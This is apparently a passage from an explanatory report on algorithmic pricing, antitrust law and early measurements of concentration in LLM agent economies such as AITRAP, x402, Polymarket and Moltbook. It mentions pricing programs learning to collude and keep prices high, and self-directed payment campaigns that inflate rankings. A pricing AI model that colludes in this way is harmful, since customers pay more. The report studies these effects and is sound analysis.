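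In a statement on the landlord Willow Bridge, the Department of Justice argues that landlords made an agreement by licensing the software and sharing their data, because they understood that this would probably align their prices. Under this theory, the government did not need to show that landlords met to fix rents. The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolisation.

RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), RealPage may train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and may not give customers rental data for any area smaller than a state. It also may not survey landlords for private data or help them discuss pricing strategies based on such data.

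The settlement needs a judge's approval. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), which sets out Willow Bridge's own settlement, treated that approval as still pending in July 2026. Willow Bridge's settlement also bars it from using outside software that limits how far recommended rents can fall, unless Willow Bridge or the building's owner sets the limit. Such a limit could keep rents high even if the software had no private data.

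The renters' cases ended with settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). That is less than a third of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies for a single year, though the settlements and the estimate may not cover the same apartments. Some states can still seek civil fines.

Limits on the use of private data would do little to prevent collusion among German fuel stations, because their pricing software could learn to collude from competitors' prices, which German law requires stations to publish.

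### When concentration is lawful

Large shares and matching prices are not illegal in themselves in the US or the EU:

| Situation | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| One firm wins most sales through skill or luck | Lawful | Lawful, but a dominant firm has extra duties |
| Independent algorithms settle on high prices | Lawful without an agreement | Lawful without an agreement or concerted practice |
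| Competitors share private data through one supplier | Can be an illegal agreement | Can be an illegal concerted practice |
| A dominant firm charges very high prices | Generally lawful | Illegal if the prices are unfair |
| Two large competitors merge | Illegal if it may substantially lessen competition | Prohibited if it would significantly impede competition |

Monopolisation under US law requires exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished such conduct from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". This distinction protects the winners in most mathematical models of concentration. An agent that takes over a betting pool by predicting better succeeds through business acumen, and a seller that comes to dominate a Pólya urn model does so by accident.

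Low prices rarely count as exclusionary. A US plaintiff has to show that a firm priced below cost and was likely to recover its losses later. EU law can also prohibit prices that cover a dominant firm's variable costs but not its total costs, if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The programs in the predation simulations drove out rivals without pricing below cost, so their owners would probably not be liable under either standard. It is unclear what would count as a "plan" if a program learned its strategy by trial and error.

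Parallel pricing is hard to challenge under competition law. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the programs learned to collude. Competitors that use the same software supplier aren't automatically breaking the law either. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data.

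In EU law, a concerted practice is broader than an agreement but still requires some form of contact. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be presumed to have colluded if they knew of the message and did not object.

EU law can also treat a dominant firm's unfairly high prices as an abuse, regardless of how the firm became dominant. Authorities seldom bring such cases, partly because it is hard to determine what price would have been fair. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by imposing duties on the largest online platforms based mainly on their size and role, without requiring proof of abuse, but it covers only a few companies.

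The HHI matters mainly in merger law. Under US agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, the level of a market with about 5.6 equal firms. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a merger of firms with 8% and 7% would add 112. The guidelines also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100. RealPage's 2017 purchase would have far exceeded these limits and the higher ones then in force.

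The merger guidelines do not apply when firms grow without merging, so they would not cover a case where one AI agent kept winning customers until the HHI rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits pressuring others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends, and makes it harder to get a lawsuit dismissed early. The law covers only algorithms that at least two parties use, so it probably would not cover independent programs that learn to collude.

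New York and Connecticut regulate software used to set rents. New York's law, in force since December 2025, restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. A federal court has temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The state has asked the court to reconsider. Connecticut's law, in effect since January 2026, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' nonpublic data.

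### Rules based on outcomes

None of these laws would stop an agent from taking over a market by doing its job well, or independent programs from learning to keep prices high. The case for rules based on outcomes is that customers pay the same extra amount whether or not firms communicated. Such rules could apply when margins or market shares pass some limit, so nobody would have to prove intent.

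Clark and Ershov give two reasons why authorities have concentrated on communication instead. High prices can have causes other than collusion, and human colluders keep their pricing rules in their heads. Algorithms weaken the second reason because authorities can inspect them. Some economists therefore propose banning pricing rules that support collusion. An authority could test a program in a simulated market before its release and flag it if it punished competitors' price cuts.

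Testing pricing algorithms seems more promising than reading their code. Clark and Ershov write that the code specifies an algorithm's pricing rules directly, but a neural network's strategy is spread over many numbers that are hard to interpret. But a test could miss collusion that takes a year to develop, as the collusion at the fuel stations apparently did.

In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested other changes that could be made if stronger evidence of harm emerged. In some cases, firms would have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and suppliers of pricing software could become liable for their customers' collusion.

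The main objection to outcome rules is that they can punish efficient firms. Suppose the law capped every seller's market share at 30%. A seller with 29% that cut its costs and prices would soon reach the cap, and would then have to raise its prices again or turn customers away. Its competitors would have less reason to improve, and customers would pay more.

A rule against high margins or rising prices could have similar effects. Rent-setting software lowered rents in the recession because it responded faster to demand, and it raised them in the recovery partly for the same reason. Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) argues that even the existing lawsuits and state laws may discourage useful software. Terziev and Gulker argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that vague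 and differing state laws leave companies unsure what is legal.

The objection is strong against automatic caps and fines but much weaker against using outcomes to choose which markets to investigate. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that tests like theirs could help justify a closer look at a company's algorithms. Investigators could then check whether high rents came from coordination or from faster responses to demand.

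Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously and persistently failing, even if no company has broken the law. As a last resort, it can require a dominant company to sell part of its business. These powers could be used against concentration that nobody planned, but a company that grew by serving customers better might reasonably see a forced sale as a punishment for success.

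## First measurements of deployed LLM agent economies

Activity, payments and profits are highly concentrated on several live platforms that AI agents use. But the published data are weak evidence of drift, because they don't track how much each agent's owner holds over time. Many of the accounts may also be run by people or simple bots rather than LLM agents. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system combines agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy and sustained interaction on a large scale.

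### A posting economy with 22 models

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a platform that opened in October 2026. It has 22 seats, each run by a different LLM. The agents earn credits by posting pieces of reasoning, often building on each other's posts. They produced about 96,000 posts in nine days.

AITRAP taxes each day's earnings at 25% up to 200 credits, 50% between 200 and 400, and 75% above 400. Before refunds, an agent that earns 800 credits in a day keeps 350, while one that earns 200 keeps 150. The tax reduces the ratio of their earnings from 4 to about 2.3.

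Lei and Lei measured concentration with the platform's activity score, which seems to depend heavily on how often agents build on a seat's posts. One seat scored 7,782 with eight posts, while another scored 20,141 with 33,952 posts. The top four seats' share of the total score fell from 97.2% on October 19 to 49.4% on October 25.

The top ten seats still had 92–93% of activity after the fall. Their earlier share is unknown, but it was at least 97.2%, because the top four alone had that much. Activity therefore spread mainly to the seats ranked fifth to tenth, whose combined share rose from at most 2.8% to about 43%.

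Concentration appears to have fallen in a single shift rather than a steady trend. With the top four at 97.2%, the Gini coefficient must have been at least 0.79 on October 19. By October 22 it was 0.58, and it hardly changed over the next three days.

The cause is unclear because the platform changed several rules at almost the same time, and there was no comparison platform that kept the old ones. On October 19, it replaced its old tax, which had rates from 0% to 98%, with the current one. Two days later, it raised the rewards for some kinds of post and changed how software chose some agents' next actions. The tax change is the least likely cause of the three, since it lowered the top rate and raised the bottom one. The new action rule could have spread activity without any change in how well the models competed.

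High activity also does not necessarily mean that a seat was wealthy, because a seat with a high score could have lost much of its income to tax. Lei and Lei do not report how many credits each seat held.

The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform and posted on it through a seat called agentglm_core. This appears to be the seat listed as agentglm, which had the second-highest activity score on October 25. The study's public archive lacks the data from October 19 and October 25, so outsiders can't check the two top-4 figures. Lei and Lei disclose the conflict of interest and the gaps in the archive, but the result still needs independent confirmation.

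### Payments through x402

x402 is a payment protocol that lets an AI agent pay automatically for data or computing power, often a fraction of a cent at a time. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. The Gini was 0.987 for the number of payments each wallet made and 0.998 for the number each recipient received.

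About 85% of these payments stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets, so they were not trade between independent parties. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves. Such payments cost almost nothing because intermediaries covered the transaction fees, and they could raise a service's place in public rankings. Only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service in the main public catalogue, though genuine trade could have been worth up to $20.3 million.

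The Gini coefficient for payments per wallet therefore mostly reflects who ran the largest automated payment campaigns. It was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in spring 2026. This is one of the few time series available, and it shows no steady rise.

The population of paying wallets also changed too much between October and January for a simple comparison. The number of wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The blockchain does not show whether an LLM decided to pay or how much money the wallet's owner had left.

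### Profits on prediction markets

Polymarket is a cryptocurrency-based market where people and programs bet on events such as elections. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) examined 3.1 million wallets that traded between November 2022 and August 2026. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the amount traded, and the Gini coefficient was 0.962.

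Trading a lot doesn't necessarily make money, but profits are concentrated too. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of profits.

Bots seem to earn much of this money. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an analysis for Bloomberg by Silverman, Popper and Patino, counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 in total. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, these accounts made a combined profit of $131 million, most of it in 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. All other accounts lost the same amount overall. Most of the bots also lost money. Trading frequency doesn't reveal whether an account uses an LLM, and a very active person could also meet the definition.

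Joshua Della Vedova, who devised this definition of a bot, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the winning bots but bought late and at worse prices. For example, a trader who pays 90 cents for a contract worth $1 if correct, and is right 85% of the time, loses 5 cents per contract on average, while one who pays 60 cents and is right 65% of the time gains 5 cents. The advantage of buying at better prices can't arise in the betting-pool model, where everyone gets the same odds.

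Akey and colleagues also found that traders' monthly performance was modestly persistent, but they caution that this may reflect which traders are in the sample rather than skill. Even real persistence would not show that the leaders' share of wealth was growing, because traders can withdraw their profits.

### Attention and inactive accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents receive upvotes rather than money. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in the first 12 days. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, found that engagement was less concentrated, with the top 1% of agents accounting for 29% of it.

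The 25% of accounts that started posting earliest received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the 25% that started last. Cumulative advantage could explain this gap, but the early accounts also had more time to collect votes, and Price and colleagues did not correct for that.

The votes are also unreliable. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that outsiders could edit Moltbook's database until February 1. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the platform for 40 days and found that the account with the most karma, Moltbook's reputation score, had made only four posts. They conclude that the leading accounts did not earn their karma by participating.

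Early leads may not have lasted. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that a few agents wrote a large share of comments, but none gained lasting influence.

Inactive accounts can make the Gini almost meaningless. If a fraction *a* of accounts have made at least one post, and the Gini among them is $G_{\text{active}}$, then the Gini for all accounts is

$$G_{\text{all}} = 1 - a\,(1 - G_{\text{active}})$$

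Price and colleagues report a Gini of 0.60 for the number of posts per account. This must include accounts that only commented. The accounts that posted made about two posts each on average and at least one, so the Gini among them can't exceed about 0.49. The formula gives these estimates for other ways of counting:

| Accounts included | Number of accounts | Gini for posts |
|---|---|---|
| Those that posted | 10,191 | About 0.41 |
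| Those that posted or commented | 15,083 | 0.60 |
| All registered agents | About 1.5 million | About 0.996 |

All three rows describe the same posts. The last row is only approximate because it treats every agent outside the sample as inactive. It still shows how a platform can look almost completely concentrated because most of its registered agents never did anything.

Agents that leave cause a similar problem in cumulative totals, because their old posts and votes still count. Of the Moltbook agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day study.

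### Linking accounts to owners

Counting each account separately can hide concentration when one owner has many accounts. x402 payments reach the blockchain through intermediaries, which used 129 addresses on Base. Counted by address, the HHI was 292, equivalent to about 34 equal-sized firms. But one intermediary handled 63.5% of payments, spread over many addresses. Counted by intermediary, that share alone contributes about 4,030 to the HHI, so the market was equivalent to at most 2.5 equal-sized firms.

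Nine addresses each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments. Such similar shares suggest that software was dividing the work evenly among them, since independent competitors would be unlikely to match so closely.

The same problem affects the paying wallets. It takes 112 wallets to account for more than half of all payments, but only three operators.

Grouping wallets can also exaggerate concentration. Ling and colleagues linked wallets partly by whether their money came from the same source. A company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may fund them all from one account, so its customers could look like a single operator.

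Polymarket's public records don't identify wallet owners. According to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), one person may use several wallets, and several people may share one. By contrast, data from the regulated exchange Kalshi distinguish individual users without naming them. Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that users with more than 5,000 trades each made 79% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. The data cover only about a month, so presumably few users traded that often. This suggests that counting wallets instead of people doesn't fully explain the heavy concentration on prediction markets.

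On AITRAP, treating some of the seats as belonging to one owner raises the top-4 share on October 25 from 49.4% to 56.7%.

On Moltbook, one owner could register many agents. In early February 2026, Wiz found about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 120,811 agents that posted between late January and early March, so the average doesn't show how many active agents a typical owner had. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports that a person has to claim each agent through an account on the social network X, and that 97% of the 181,946 agents in its data have an X account listed. One person can have several X accounts, though, so different accounts don't always mean different owners.

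### Records that would measure drift

The table compares the available data, including Anthropic's Project Deal:

| Setting | What researchers counted | Owner known? | Model known? | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITRAP | Activity score | Partly | Yes | Nine days |
| x402 | Payments | Estimated from funding | No | Nine months, with quarterly Ginis |
| Polymarket | Trading and profits | No | No | Trades since 2022, mostly reported as totals |
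| Moltbook | Posts, comments and votes | Partly, through X accounts | No | 12 to 40 days |
| Project Deal | Deals and prices | Yes | Yes | One week |

Project Deal has the best information about owners and models, but it was too short to show whether early gains led to later ones.

A good test of drift would record each owner's total holdings across all accounts, for example every month for a year. It would list deposits and withdrawals separately, because $10,000 that an owner adds is not a gain from the market. It would also record which model and version each agent used and when the owner changed it. Without these records, researchers couldn't tell whether an agent pulled ahead through luck, a better model or more money to invest.

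Records of entry and exit are just as important. Suppose ten owners have $100 each, and five withdraw their money. The HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,000, although nobody has become richer. If five owners instead lose everything to the other five in equal amounts, the HHI also rises to 2,000, but the remaining five have $200 each. The shares are identical in both cases, so researchers need to know whether the five who left withdrew their money or lost it.

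Researchers also need to know the rules in force, which may differ from the published ones. In one large group of AITRAP posts, 354 met the four conditions that Lei and Lei had worked out for a bonus, but only 36 received it, mainly because payment also depended on whether another agent later built on the post.

Exchanges usually know an account's balance but not which model controls it, while AI companies know which model a customer uses but not what the customer's agent earns elsewhere. They could give researchers records that can be matched, with customers' names replaced by random codes. Polymarket would be a practical place to start because its public trades already let researchers follow each wallet's gains and losses, though they don't show who owns the wallets or which ones LLM agents control.
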